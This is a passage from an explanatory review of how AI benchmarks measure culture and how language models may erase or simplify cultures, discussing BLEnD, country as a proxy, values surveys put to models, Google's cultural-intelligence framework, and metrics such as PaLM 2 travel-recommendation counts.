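- *Culture as bias* appears in the stereotypes a model repeats. BBQ tests for these with questions about social groups.

The first three resemble the list, the survey and the performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues added the fourth, bias, specifically for AI. They found that most of the prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge and preference, which are the easiest to score.

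They also describe six design flaws. The counts below come from their chart, which has 21 rows, although they refer to 20 benchmarks.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Benchmarks with the fault | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Material comes from online groups that are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 | Yes |
| Nation-state as proxy | National borders stand in for cultural ones | 6 | Yes |
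| Annotators as representatives | A few people speak for a whole group | 16 | Yes |
| Moral simplification | Survey scales replace moral reasoning | 7 | No |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer counts as the truth | 6 | No |
| Lack of context | Questions omit the history and the situation | 4 | No |

The faults are more useful as a checklist than as statistics, because the sample is small and deliberately chosen, and the text and chart sometimes disagree. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that BBQ lacks context and that LLM-GLOBE, a test of values, relies on too few annotators, but the chart doesn't show either fault. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) describes a much larger review with similar findings, in which Wu and colleagues surveyed 105 benchmarks and found that they concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national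 categories.

AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that social scientists help lead the work from the start and that communities help design the scenarios. They would keep nationality as one layer among several, let annotators explain themselves and dissent, and map where people disagree. They don't show that a benchmark built this way predicts anything better, and they leave the effect on real applications to future research.

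### BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday life

In *BLEnD*, the benchmark in the last column, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried hard to avoid trivia and test everyday knowledge that people rarely write down, such as what preschool children eat as a snack. They asked native speakers from 16 countries and regions to propose questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. They removed any that fitted only one country, which left 500 questions to ask everywhere, in 13 languages. Normally five people from each place answered each question, giving up to three answers each.

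The test has two forms. In the short-answer form, a model scores a point for giving any answer that an annotator gave. In the multiple-choice form, only the answer with the most votes is correct, and the wrong options come from other countries' answers. A multiple-choice question therefore works only where countries differ, so this form leaves out whatever they have in common. This illustrates Abu-Lughod's argument that the concept of culture emphasizes differences between groups.

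Myung and colleagues tested 16 models available by 2024. These were the average scores for short answers in the local language:

| Place | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| United States | 79% |
| Spain | 69% |
| Iran | 51% |
| North Korea | 42% |
| Northern Nigeria | 21% |
| Ethiopia | 12% |

GPT-4 did best overall, but even its scores for different places were up to 57 percentage points apart. Newer models have long since replaced all the models tested, so the percentages are a baseline for repeat tests but weak evidence about current systems. The scores also mix knowledge of a place with skill in its language. The models did worse on questions in Amharic, Azerbaijani or Sundanese than on the same questions in English, so part of Ethiopia's low score reflects the models' weak Amharic.

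The wrong answers also reveal patterns that the percentage of correct answers does not. Reviewers judged 48% of the GPT-4 errors they examined for Ethiopia to be stereotypical. Asked about food in West Java, GPT-4 often answered "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the question. About 18% of the answers reviewers examined for North Korea used words that only South Koreans use.

AlKhamissi and colleagues classify BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics. Knowledge fits, but dynamics is hard to see, since each question stands alone, with no speaker or situation. They also say that BLEnD doesn't assume consensus, which seems too generous. Across the dataset, the most popular answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of 5. Myung and colleagues drop a multiple-choice question if no two annotators agree, but an answer with two votes can still become the only correct one.

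Myung and colleagues required annotators to be native speakers who came from the place in question and had spent more than half their lives there. A 30-year-old Korean who left Seoul for Toronto at 16 would qualify, though her idea of a school lunch would date from at least fourteen years ago. She would also make up a fifth of the South Korean panel, which had only five people.

Most of the annotators whom Myung and colleagues recruited for China, Indonesia and Iran through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, had lived in other countries. Only one of the 59 annotators for China had always lived there, as had two of 40 for Indonesia and four of 50 for Iran, compared with 74 of 86 for Greece. Presumably the platform reached mostly emigrants from the first three countries.

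Whether this is a fault depends on the definition of culture. If culture is a list of current habits, old memories are a source of error. But the woman in Toronto is also one of Abu-Lughod's "halfies", and excluding her would define Koreanness by residence. A practical solution would be to record when each annotator lived in the country and check whether emigrants and residents answer differently, since the problem is small if they don't.

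### How well a country stands in for a culture

Taras and colleagues give two conditions for using country as a proxy: people within a country must resemble each other, and people in different countries must differ. Both are testable, because one can split the variation in people's scores into two parts:

*total variance = variance between country averages + variance within countries*

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's value dimensions and found that about 80% of the variance in values lay within countries. That share would be zero if country were a perfect proxy for culture.

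Suppose we pick two countries at random, then one person from each. If country explained none of the variance in scores, the person from the higher-scoring country would have the higher score 50% of the time. If country explains 20% of the variance, and scores follow a bell curve, this rises to about 65%. Nationality carries some information about a person's values, but anyone who used it to guess which of the two people scores higher would be wrong about a third of the time.

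Other estimates are lower still. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey, which gives about 57% by the same calculation. But that figure is for individual survey questions, and single answers are noisier than scores built from several. Noise also inflates the 80% figure, because careless answers count as variation within a country. People from the same country therefore probably differ somewhat less than the 80% suggests.

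Country does sometimes work as a proxy for culture. Taras and colleagues point out that schools, media and political institutions have tended to stop at national borders. BLEnD's sample answers fit this. All five Algerian annotators said that schools teach French, and all five British annotators named Christmas as the holiday when families reunite. But on street food, the British annotators split evenly between kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips. Country may therefore be a good proxy for school subjects but a poor one for snacks or values, and a benchmark's makers could check this for each topic before relying on it.

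Country is a worse proxy for culture where outsiders drew the borders. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Myung and colleagues sensibly cover northern Nigeria separately, though that region is also culturally diverse.

Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. Vas Taras told Quartz, in *Why you shouldn't identify your colleagues with their home country*, that income predicts a person's cultural values better than nationality does. If so, a benchmark with one score per country could miss a large gap between how well a model serves a lawyer and a street trader in Lagos. Management researchers have known for decades that nationality is a flawed proxy for culture, and many respond by adding a paragraph on limitations, though Taras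 and colleagues note that "acknowledging limitations does not resolve them".

### Putting values surveys to language models

Many researchers give language models the same surveys that Hofstede and others gave to people. They compare a model's answers with national averages, and report which country the model most resembles. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions behind this method:

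- *Stability*: the answers reflect the model rather than the layout of the questionnaire.
- *Extrapolability*: a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others.
- *Steerability*: a prompt can reliably make the model answer like a member of a given culture.

They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. To measure stability, they used 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical spread between countries in the human data. That spread was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of one step on the four-point scale.

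Khan and colleagues also ran a less direct test. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting pairs, such as one individualist and one collectivist, and asked the models which applicant they preferred. The models' preferences again depended on how the question was asked.

The other two assumptions held up no better. When Khan and colleagues grouped models and countries using only some of Hofstede's dimensions, the groupings were close to random. Even carefully optimised prompts produced erratic answers unlike those of any human population. The researchers also revisited a study in which a model had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. When they added indifference as an option, the study's main findings no longer held.

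*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared models' value scores for many countries with survey data from people. The models' scores for all the countries clustered near the middle of the scale, while the human scores did not. A model that gives every country a middling score will look well aligned with any country that happens to be average. The paper therefore introduces a measure that also considers how far a model's answers for each country depart from the model's global average.

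A model that gives unstable answers to multiple-choice questions may still have cultural leanings. It might, for example, write stories with a consistent American slant. According to Bagheri Nezhad's summary, Kabir and colleagues found that open-ended questions can lead to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones. Johnson's method of averaging over several phrasings helps, but if presentation affects the answers more than country does, the average depends on which phrasings the researcher includes. Models newer than the five that Khan and colleagues tested may also give more stable answers. Anyone who reports that a model "thinks like" a particular country should at least reverse the order of the answer options and check whether the result holds.

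### Google's framework for cultural intelligence

The most ambitious recent attempt to organise all this is *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, which a large team at Google published in 2026. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Rida Qadri, two of the three researchers who had warned against positivism in 2022, are among its authors. The team expressly sidesteps the dispute over definitions and offers a "vocabulary of culture" with three domains:

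- *Cultural production* is what people make, such as food, clothes, buildings and music.
- *Behaviour and practices* are what people do, such as weddings, festivals and sports.
- *Knowledge and values* are what people think and believe, including norms, history, religion and stereotypes.

Each domain divides into topics, and each topic into narrower facets. To build the vocabulary, the team collected categories from existing benchmarks, expanded them with the help of a language model, and reconciled them with categories from anthropology, sociology and linguistics. Some team members, from different disciplines, then reviewed the draft.

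The team then describes three abilities a model needs. *Sensing* means recognising that a request depends on culture, as "How should I address a professor?" does, unlike a question about the area of a circle. *Scoping* means working out whose culture is relevant from a place name, a dialect word or earlier conversation. If someone asks whether chips are served hot or cold, the model should recognise that British and American chips are different foods and avoid assuming that the user is American. *Fluency* means answering well, which requires accurate and broad knowledge, a fair picture of variety (an Indian breakfast might be parathas in the north and idli or dosa in the south), and an appropriate manner, as in a formal Japanese email.

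Much of the design follows the 2022 warning. The team separates questions of fact from judgements of appropriateness, which usually need human raters from varied backgrounds, and accepts that a question may have several right answers. It doubts that any single number can sum up cultural intelligence, and lets developers weight the indicators to suit their purpose. It also recognises that a test that rewards conformity to dominant norms could help entrench an oppressive status quo.

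The vocabulary is harder to defend because it presents culture as "the sum of its building blocks", which is essentially the list of traits with values added. Prabhakaran and colleagues had argued in 2022 that culture is not a static variable. The new framework handles change by updating a store of cultural knowledge, so each test still compares a model with a fixed version of a culture. Communities can help fill the store, but researchers chose its categories.

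One of the team's own examples shows the risk. A user asks how to disagree with a boss, and the ideal model sensibly asks for context first. If the user is Dutch, it then recommends a direct debate, citing low power distance. If the user is Japanese, it recommends tact or a private word. This applies Hofstede's country-level score to an individual, and because values vary so much within countries, it would be bad advice for many Dutch employees.

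The framework avoids the cruder kind of positivism, in which every output has one correct cultural score, but it only partly addresses the warning against treating culture as fixed and measurable. It includes no test results, so it is too early to say whether the indicators measure what they are meant to.

### "When is culture?"

In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Daniel Mwesigwa argues that giving culture a fixed definition in a dataset risks stereotyping people. Softmax is a function that turns a model's raw scores for possible next words into probabilities, and Mwesigwa uses it as a metaphor for AI's tendency to favour common expressions over rare ones. The metaphor is loose, because softmax still gives a rare word some probability, and a model that picked words in those proportions would sometimes use it.

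Under Google's idea of sensing, the answer to Mwesigwa's question depends on the request, whereas Mwesigwa is interested in the relation between people and their situation. One of Google's examples of a culture-free question, the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit, shows the difference. The number is the same for everyone, but most of the world uses Celsius. If a teacher in Nairobi asked for the boiling point without naming a unit and got 212 degrees, the answer would use an American default unit even though the fact itself is culture-free.

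Mwesigwa accepts that cultures have some things in common. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argued that people could not communicate across cultures unless they shared something, such as the ability to reason and learn from examples, and a certain concern for others. Mwesigwa wants evaluators to work out how such universals relate to particular customs, but gives no procedure. Evaluators could, for example, show people the same output in several settings and ask when its cultural content starts to matter.

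Zhou and colleagues also treat culture as something people do. Some researchers collect cultural "facts" from social media, in the form "in this group, people believe that". Zhou and colleagues conclude that this method can only capture stereotypes, because people mostly write such sentences about habits they have noticed, often other people's, as in posts about culture shock, and the dataset misses habits nobody remarks on.

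Their example is that many people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". Saying "pop" is a habit, while the idea that Midwesterners say "pop" is a belief about them, which can persist after the habit ends. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms from the city's immigrant, industrial past, although many residents now work in health care or universities.

Zhou and colleagues use "stereotype" in a technical sense from linguistics, to mean a form that people openly comment on. A stereotype in this sense can be true, so the conclusion is less damning than it sounds. Still, the argument applies beyond social media. BLEnD's annotators answer questions about what "people from the UK" like to eat, so they report an impression of their country. Asking them what they ate last week would measure eating habits more directly.

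For practical work, Zhou and colleagues recommend *localisation*, the software industry's term for adapting a product to a specific audience. Developers first name the application and its users, then ask which differences matter. For a health chatbot, how well users understand medical language may matter more than their nationality. A recipe app can safely suggest local ingredients, but a health service that adapts its advice to a patient's presumed culture may stigmatise the patient.

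This is probably the most usable of the alternatives, since developers can ask users whether the product suits them. But it captures cultural barriers better than representational harm. A company could adapt a picture book to suit schoolchildren in Ohio and still show them a Peshawar of nothing but dust and rickshaws. Nobody would ask the people of Peshawar about it, because they are not the book's audience.

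## What cultural erasure is

Prabhakaran and colleagues' 2022 definition of cultural erasure is enough to recognise a blatant case but not to settle a disputed one. The underlying idea comes from television research done about fifty years earlier.

### From television to language models

*Violence in Television Drama* (1972), by the communication researcher George Gerbner, analysed 762 leading characters from American network drama between 1967 and 1969 and found that at least three quarters were male. Gerbner thought this imbalance was more telling than one in a real crowd, because writers invent each character for a purpose, and women typically got leading parts only when the plot needed romance or a family. "Representation in the fictional world signifies social existence," he wrote, and "absence means symbolic annihilation". The annihilation is symbolic because it physically harms nobody,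 but viewers learn from it which groups of people matter.

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman, in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978), widened the term "symbolic annihilation" to cover condemnation and trivialisation as well as absence. Studies from 1954 to 1975 had repeatedly found about two men for every woman on American television, although women made up 51% of the population. Among female characters, working women were more likely than housewives to be villains, and single women were more likely than married women to be victims of violence.

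In the soap operas Tuchman discussed, about half the characters were women, but they had lower standing than the men. Most of the characters with professional jobs were men, and female doctors mainly fetched files and filled in forms while male doctors performed surgery. A count of appearances would have missed this inequality.

According to Tuchman's *reflection hypothesis*, broadcasters who want large audiences repeat the values those audiences already hold, often without noticing. She did not suppose that anyone had planned this. Profit does not seem to be the whole explanation, since Muriel Cantor found much the same message about women on public television. A language model could likewise reproduce the gaps in its training text without any developer choosing them.

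The evidence about effects on viewers was weaker. Tuchman inferred much of the likely harm to girls from research showing that children imitate what they watch. Critics later attacked the methods and concepts of Gerbner's theory of how television influences viewers, according to a 2021 article in the film journal *Filmicon*. In *Gender*, Rosalind Gill remarks on the "extraordinary confidence" of early verdicts such as Tuchman's. AI researchers who borrow the term are therefore drawing on work that documented a pattern of portrayal well but established its effects on people with much less certainty.

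Television also differs from AI in that every household watching a programme saw the same cast, so anyone could count who was in it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and no single answer can include every group, so someone who complains that a group is missing has to specify which set of answers it is missing from.

### Omission, trivialisation and simplification

Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, applied Tuchman's idea to language models and divided it into *omission*, where a culture does not appear at all, and *simplification*, where it appears only in a one-dimensional form. They connect simplification with what the Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie calls a "single story", a narrative that outsiders attach to a group and that crowds out everything else about it. In their tests, a model's descriptions of African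 cities covered economic matters more often, and culture less often, than its descriptions of European ones.

This scheme has no separate category for *trivialisation*, which means presenting a culture as something that nobody need take seriously. Trivialisation often accompanies simplification, but either can occur alone. A paragraph that describes Lagos purely as a centre of trade simplifies the city without trivialising it. A long and varied article about a people's dances, masks and costumes may still trivialise them if it treats everything as entertainment for visitors. A measure that counts topics could detect the simplification in the paragraph but would probably miss the trivialisation in the article. The scheme also omits condemnation, which Tuchman included, presumably because AI researchers study open contempt separately, as hateful or demeaning text.

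Whether something counts as omission or simplification depends on the unit being considered, such as a region or a city. When Qadri and colleagues collected travel recommendations from a model, every suggestion for Northern Europe was London. These answers simplified the region by reducing it to one city, and omitted cities such as Oslo and Dublin.

### Six components of erasure

Omission and simplification both imply a comparison with something fuller, which researchers have often left unstated. In their 2026 paper on defining erasure, Liu and colleagues list six things an analyst has to specify. Their main example is an automatic summary of a news article, which contains the sentence "He then died in an officer-involved shooting."

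- The *target* is who or what may be missing. It can be a group, an identity, a way of speaking, an idea or a history. In the example, it is the role of the police in the man's death.
- The *object of analysis* is the place where the analyst looks for erasure, in this case the summary.
- The *background conditions* are social or historical patterns that the analyst thinks a system should not repeat. Here, the pattern is the news media's habit of playing down the use of deadly force by the police.
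- The *base knowledge* is the information that the output ought to reflect. For a summary, this is the original article.
- The *alternative* is a better output that reflects the same base knowledge and does less to repeat the background conditions. Liu and colleagues suggest "police officers shot and killed him".
- The *de-emphasis* is the way in which the actual output gives the target less prominence than the alternative does. The phrase "officer-involved shooting" obscures who fired.

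An output erases a target if it gives the target less emphasis than a suitable alternative would. An analyst can specify the components of this definition in any order, starting from a sentence that looks wrong or from a pattern familiar from newspapers.

Judging a system against the base knowledge avoids blaming it for omissions in its source. If the article left out who fired, the summariser could not have included it, and any erasure happened when the journalist wrote the article. The target also need not be the victim. The police lose nothing when a summary omits their role. Liu and colleagues mention a similar case, in which accounts of colonial history harm Indigenous communities by leaving out the colonising states.

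Something can be de-emphasized without being left out. When the British diver Tom Daley announced in 2013 that he was in a relationship with a man, he added that he still fancied girls. Most of the print coverage called him gay anyway, hiding his apparent bisexuality by adding a wrong label. Image-tagging software might give a picture of a suffragist march the tags "people", "walking" and "street", which are accurate but don't convey the purpose of the march. A search engine can also place a document far down a list without removing it.

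### A festival without its religion

An invented example shows how the six components apply to a culture. Ethiopian Orthodox Christians commemorate the baptism of Jesus at Timkat, a festival in January. Priests carry *tabots*, sacred tablets associated with the Ark of the Covenant, to a pool or river and bless the water. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise an encyclopedia article that explains this, and it writes: "Timkat is a colourful Ethiopian street festival in January, with processions, music and water-splashing that attract many tourists."

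| Component | In the Timkat example |
|---|---|
| Target | The religious meaning of Timkat for Orthodox Christians |
| Object of analysis | The one-sentence summary |
| Background conditions | A habit among outside writers of treating African religion as a spectacle |
| Base knowledge | The encyclopedia article |
| Alternative | "At Timkat, Ethiopian Orthodox Christians commemorate the baptism of Jesus with processions and a blessing of water." |
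| De-emphasis | The baptism and the blessing disappear, while colour and tourists become prominent |

Everything in the summary is true, but the alternative uses no more words, so lack of space doesn't justify the omissions. Readers can easily check much of the table against the texts, but not the background conditions, which the verdict depends on. For example, a summary of Christmas in Britain that mentioned trees, presents and turkey but not the birth of Jesus would leave out just as much. Many people wouldn't mind, because plenty of British households celebrate Christmas without religion and few outsiders treat British Christianity as a spectacle.

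For an Ethiopian Muslim, the pattern to avoid might instead be equating Ethiopia with Orthodox Christianity. The Orthodox Church was Ethiopia's state church until 1974, and about a third of the population is Muslim. A summary that began "Ethiopians commemorate the baptism of Jesus" would restore the religious meaning but repeat that pattern.

### How erasure differs from neighbouring faults

A *stereotype* is a fixed, overgeneralised belief about a group. Liu and colleagues point out that stereotyping often involves erasure, because a text that presents a group's members as all alike hides the variety among them. Erasure can also happen without a stereotype, for example if a model never mentions the group.

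*Misrepresentation* covers any false or distorted depiction. If the chatbot had written that Timkat marks the birth of Jesus, it would have been wrong, but whether it had erased anything would still depend on the other components. Liu and colleagues discuss an example from social media in 2024, in which ChatGPT and Claude were each asked for three female deep learning researchers and both included Yoshua Bengio, a man. They count this as erasure of the women who could have been listed instead, because women have faced discrimination in science. They find it harder to argue that the lists erased Bengio's gender, because they could not identify a harmful pattern that this would repeat.

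*Homogenisation* means that cultures, or descriptions of them, become more alike. A model that described Timkat, Diwali and Nowruz with the same sentence about colour, music and food would homogenise all three. Simplification can instead exaggerate differences, as when a description reduces a people to one unusual ritual.

*Appropriation* concerns who takes something from a culture and who benefits. If a clothing company used AI to generate patterns from Ethiopian church crosses and sold the patterns without permission, the crosses might become more visible. If the company also hid where the designs came from, it would be committing erasure as well as appropriation.

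Erasure may occur simply because a chatbot lacks the information. A follow-up question can help to detect this. If the chatbot explains the baptism when someone asks, it had the information but left it out by default. Lacking the information does not fully excuse an omission, however, because for Liu and colleagues the base knowledge depends on what people expect of a system, which may go beyond its training data. Users may expect a general chatbot trained only on English to cover traditions recorded in other languages.

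The definition also helps classify DALL-E's picture for "Heer Ranjha", which could be a cultural barrier or erasure. Liu and colleagues treat worse performance for some groups as a distinct harm that often occurs with erasure, so researchers could record both and measure them separately.

### The erasure of ways of knowing

A model may describe a culture accurately when asked but never use that culture's ideas to explain anything. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, calls the resulting loss *generative hermeneutical erasure*, where "hermeneutical" refers to how people make sense of their experience.

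The term builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, which people may suffer when their society lacks the concepts to understand what happens to them. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, for example, women struggled to explain what was wrong with how men treated them. Mollema worries about the reverse, that people gradually lose concepts they already have and trust because AI systems keep explaining the world in other terms.

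Mollema's example comes from the Akan people, many of whom live in Ghana. In Akan thought, *okra* gives life to the body, *sunsum* is an activating principle in the person, *mogya* is blood as a person's social nature, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. On 7 July 2025, he asked ChatGPT four questions that these concepts could help answer, such as "What gives life to the body?" None of the answers mentioned them. He accepts that language models can define the words, but objects that they do not use the concepts unprompted.

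Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, had already described *generative hermeneutical ignorance*, in which an AI system lacks the interpretive framework to understand people's experiences. Mollema illustrates this with an image from Midjourney of Spanish conquistadors smiling next to Aztec warriors. That failure to understand the conquest is different from the case of a model that can correctly explain what okra means but doesn't use it.

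It is hard to say what ChatGPT should have answered. Mollema doesn't want it to follow Akan thought by default, but thinks that the way it answers now makes real pluralism impossible. Liu and colleagues highlight this difficulty and encourage researchers to describe a better answer as well as they can. A model could include several traditions in every answer, but a student revising for a biology exam would have to read past them, and someone would have to choose among thousands of traditions. It could use Akan concepts only with users who seem to be Akan, but this would mean guessing people's beliefs from a name or location, and an Akan student might also need the biology for an exam.

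A model could also explain that the question has biological, religious and philosophical answers, and ask which the user wants. This seems the least bad option for an open question, but the model would still mention okra only on request, which was Mollema's original complaint. Evaluators who preferred different options would judge the same answer differently.

Mollema also considers the objection that cultures share much everyday knowledge, such as what to do when a fuel gauge points to E. He replies that erasure concerns the knowledge they don't share, since language models favour common ideas over rare ones. This explains which ideas would be at risk, but it doesn't show that people are losing them. Mollema did not measure whether Ghanaians who use ChatGPT think less in Akan terms.

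The fear that AI will erase cultures has a historical precedent. Kwasi Wiredu described how colonial languages displaced inherited concepts. This makes the fear reasonable, but a similar outcome is far from certain, because colonial governments and schools could force people to use a language, while most people choose to use a chatbot and can ignore what it writes.

### What nine earlier papers left out

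Liu and colleagues also used their six components to review earlier research. They searched two archives for papers on language technology that used words such as "erase" or "erasure", up to May 2025, and found nine that defined or measured erasure as a harm.

Most of the nine papers referred to unjust social patterns, but often only in phrases such as "existing power structures", without making clear who held power over whom. The base knowledge was also frequently vague, particularly for systems that people expect to cover almost any topic. The papers most often omitted the alternative, so the reviewers often had to infer from a paper's measurements what its authors would have considered a good output. For Qadri and colleagues, they guessed that a good model might write as much about culture when describing countries in the Global South as when describing those in the Global North.

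In another of the nine, Schwöbel and colleagues measured how likely a model was to complete phrases such as "I am from" with each country's name, and compared the result with the country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the two should match, when one could equally compare the model's output with where its users come from. They also can't tell whether the target is the country or its English speakers, so if Pakistan scored too low, it would be unclear who had lost something or what they had lost.

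The review is small, and its search terms would miss research that uses another term for the same problem, such as "invisibility". Even so, readers cannot judge a reported shortfall if the paper doesn't state what would have been enough.

### Hard cases

Most of the nine papers look for erasure in patterns over many outputs. Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to consider single outputs as well, and the police summary shows that one can be enough. A refusal can also be enough. Mollema mentions that when reporters asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, it replied that it could not answer.

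Travel recommendations are different because researchers have to analyse the whole set of answers. A traveller who likes art and gets Florence has no reason to complain about the absence of Accra. Suppose a fair system would suggest somewhere in West Africa once in every fifty answers. A single answer would leave the region out 98% of the time, and twenty independent answers would all leave it out 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). West Africa did not appear in any of the 280 answers that Qadri and colleagues collected, which would happen about 0.3% of the time under the same assumptions (0.98²⁸⁰). The one-in-fifty rate is invented, however, and a researcher would have to defend some such rate before treating the absence as erasure.

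Coverage in proportion to population would leave small cultures almost invisible, a problem that did not arise for Tuchman because women are about half of the population. The Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-west Russia, number roughly 80,000, or about one person in 100,000 worldwide. If a model mentioned them in proportion to their numbers, most users would never come across them. One of the nine papers, by Dev and colleagues, rejects proportion as the standard and calls for adequate coverage whatever a group's size.

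The six components support this view when a group is small partly because of past mistreatment. Norway long suppressed Sámi languages in its schools, which gave many families reason to stop identifying as Sámi, so a share proportional to their current population would perpetuate the effects of that policy. It is unclear how the definition applies to small groups without such a history. Giving all cultures equal shares would make little sense in most conversations. It seems more sensible to ask whether a culture is relevant to the question. For example, an answer about reindeer herding in northern Norway would be suspect if it left out the Sámi, however few they were.

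Unwritten knowledge makes it harder still to decide what the base knowledge should include. For example, only a few elders in one valley may know what a song means. If the base knowledge includes only written sources, no model can erase that meaning, and developers have an excuse for omitting whatever earlier writers ignored. If it includes everything the community knows, every model erases nearly all of it, and a finding of erasure no longer separates carefully built systems from careless ones. Liu and colleagues' definition permits the broader reading because it allows alternatives that a system could not realistically produce.

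A more modest alternative, which avoids both problems, is that a model may lack information about the song but should not write that the valley has no songs. An evaluator can check whether it writes "I know of no written record" or "there is no such tradition". Supplying the missing meaning would not always be an improvement, since some communities keep knowledge unwritten on purpose.

### What the analyst still decides

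Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires value judgements, but it does rule out some accusations of erasure. They tried it on a news report from Edinburgh, where men posing as police officers had targeted foreign tourists, including a Chilean man and two Chinese visitors. An automatic summary left out all the nationalities and the description of the suspects as southern European. The summary clearly gave these details less emphasis, but the researchers did not call this erasure because they could not identify a harmful pattern that it repeated. They were also unsure whether including the nationalities would make the summary better.

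Someone else could easily supply a pattern, though. A campaigner against anti-Chinese crime might want the summary to include the victims' nationality, while a campaigner against prejudice towards migrants might be glad that it omits the suspects' origin. Both could use the definition correctly. It has no rule for weighing one pattern against another, for how much de-emphasis is too much, or for who decides. But it requires each campaigner to state which pattern they have in mind and write the summary they would prefer, so other people can dispute the pattern and the summary.

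Because the definition requires a background pattern, it may also miss new kinds of erasure. If AI systems began to overlook a people whom newspapers and schools had always treated fairly, an analyst would have no earlier pattern to cite. Liu and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes examine many outputs to find the pattern. But then the same outputs would be both the evidence of erasure and the standard for judging it.

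## Metrics that count erasure

To judge whether a model erases a culture by naming it too rarely, researchers need a *baseline* for how often a satisfactory model would name it. The same counts can support opposite conclusions with different baselines.

### Cities that a travel adviser never names

In a 2025 study, Qadri and colleagues measured omission by asking PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, for travel advice through Google's developer API. Each request named one of seven interests, as in "I like art. Which city should I visit?" The other six were architecture, cultural experiences, history, museums, a spiritual journey and authentic places. The researchers put each request in four settings, including a bare question and a conversation with an educational tutor, and drew ten answers each time, for a total of 280. Software picked out the city names, and the team corrected its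 mistakes by hand.

Each region's score is the proportion of answers that mention it:

*p(region) = answers naming at least one city in the region ÷ 280*

One answer can name several cities, so the scores add up to 2.39 rather than 1. Southern Europe scored highest (0.489), followed by Western Europe (0.411) and Eastern Asia (0.407). Eight of the 22 regions scored zero: Western, Eastern and Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Melanesia, Micronesia and Polynesia. Another eight scored below 0.1, which the study calls minimal representation. London accounted for all of Northern Europe's mentions and Paris for 94% of Western Europe's.

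The study doesn't justify its 0.1 threshold, but the figure is close to an equal split. If all 22 regions had appeared equally often, each would have been in about 11% of the answers (2.39 ÷ 22). Qadri and colleagues use a different standard within regions. They object to London's dominance partly because the city has less than a tenth of Northern Europe's population.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for some regions. Southern Asia, which includes India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, scored 0.089 (25 answers), while Australia and New Zealand together scored 0.029 (8 answers). These are 3.7% and 1.2% of all regional mentions. The table divides each share by the share that a baseline would give the region, so a result below 1 means too few mentions by that baseline. The population figures are approximate.

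| Baseline | Southern Asia: expected | Actual ÷ expected | Australia and New Zealand: expected | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 22 regions | 4.5% | 0.8 | 4.5% | 0.3 |
| Share of world population | 25% | 0.15 | 0.4% | 3 |

If the baseline gives every region an equal share, Australia and New Zealand are more erased than Southern Asia. If shares are based on population, Australia and New Zealand get three times their expected share, while Southern Asia gets about a seventh of its expected share. A travel company might prefer a third baseline, based on where people travel. Southern Asia received roughly 2% of the world's international tourist arrivals in 2019, and Australia and New Zealand roughly 1%, so by that measure neither is underrepresented in PaLM 2's output. But a baseline of past visits includes the effects of whatever put travellers off, including the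 kind of portrayal that raised concern in the study.

Counting eight missing regions also gives each absence the same weight, regardless of population. If the roughly 670 regional mentions were divided in proportion to population, Micronesia, with about half a million people, would get a small fraction of one mention, so we can infer almost nothing from its absence. Eastern Africa, with nearly 500 million people, would get about 40.

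The choice of requests also affected the result. Southern Asia did well only in answers about spiritual journeys, and 68% of its mentions were of a single city, Varanasi. If the researchers had replaced that request with one about food, Southern Asia's score might have been much lower. If they had asked about beaches or wildlife, the Caribbean and Eastern Africa might have scored above zero. The length of the answers also matters, because a system that lists more cities will tend to omit fewer regions, even if it ranks the cities in the same order. In the published samples, the tutor recommended five cities to an art lover, whereas the answer to the bare question was just "Paris".

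PaLM 2 is still a poor travel adviser, since these 280 answers never mention Dakar or Lagos, which an art lover might enjoy. But the zero counts are better evidence of a narrow set of defaults than of how much each region has lost.

### Newer tests of what models recommend

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, ran a larger test of recommendations in March 2025, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o wrote 207 questions on each topic to suit different kinds of customer, such as budget-conscious or health-minded ones. It also extracted the top five recommendations from each answer. The researchers then compared two regions with a logarithm:

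*score = log((recommendations for region A + 0.5) ÷ (recommendations for region B + 0.5))*

A score of zero means equal numbers. The added halves prevent a division by zero when a region gets no recommendations at all.

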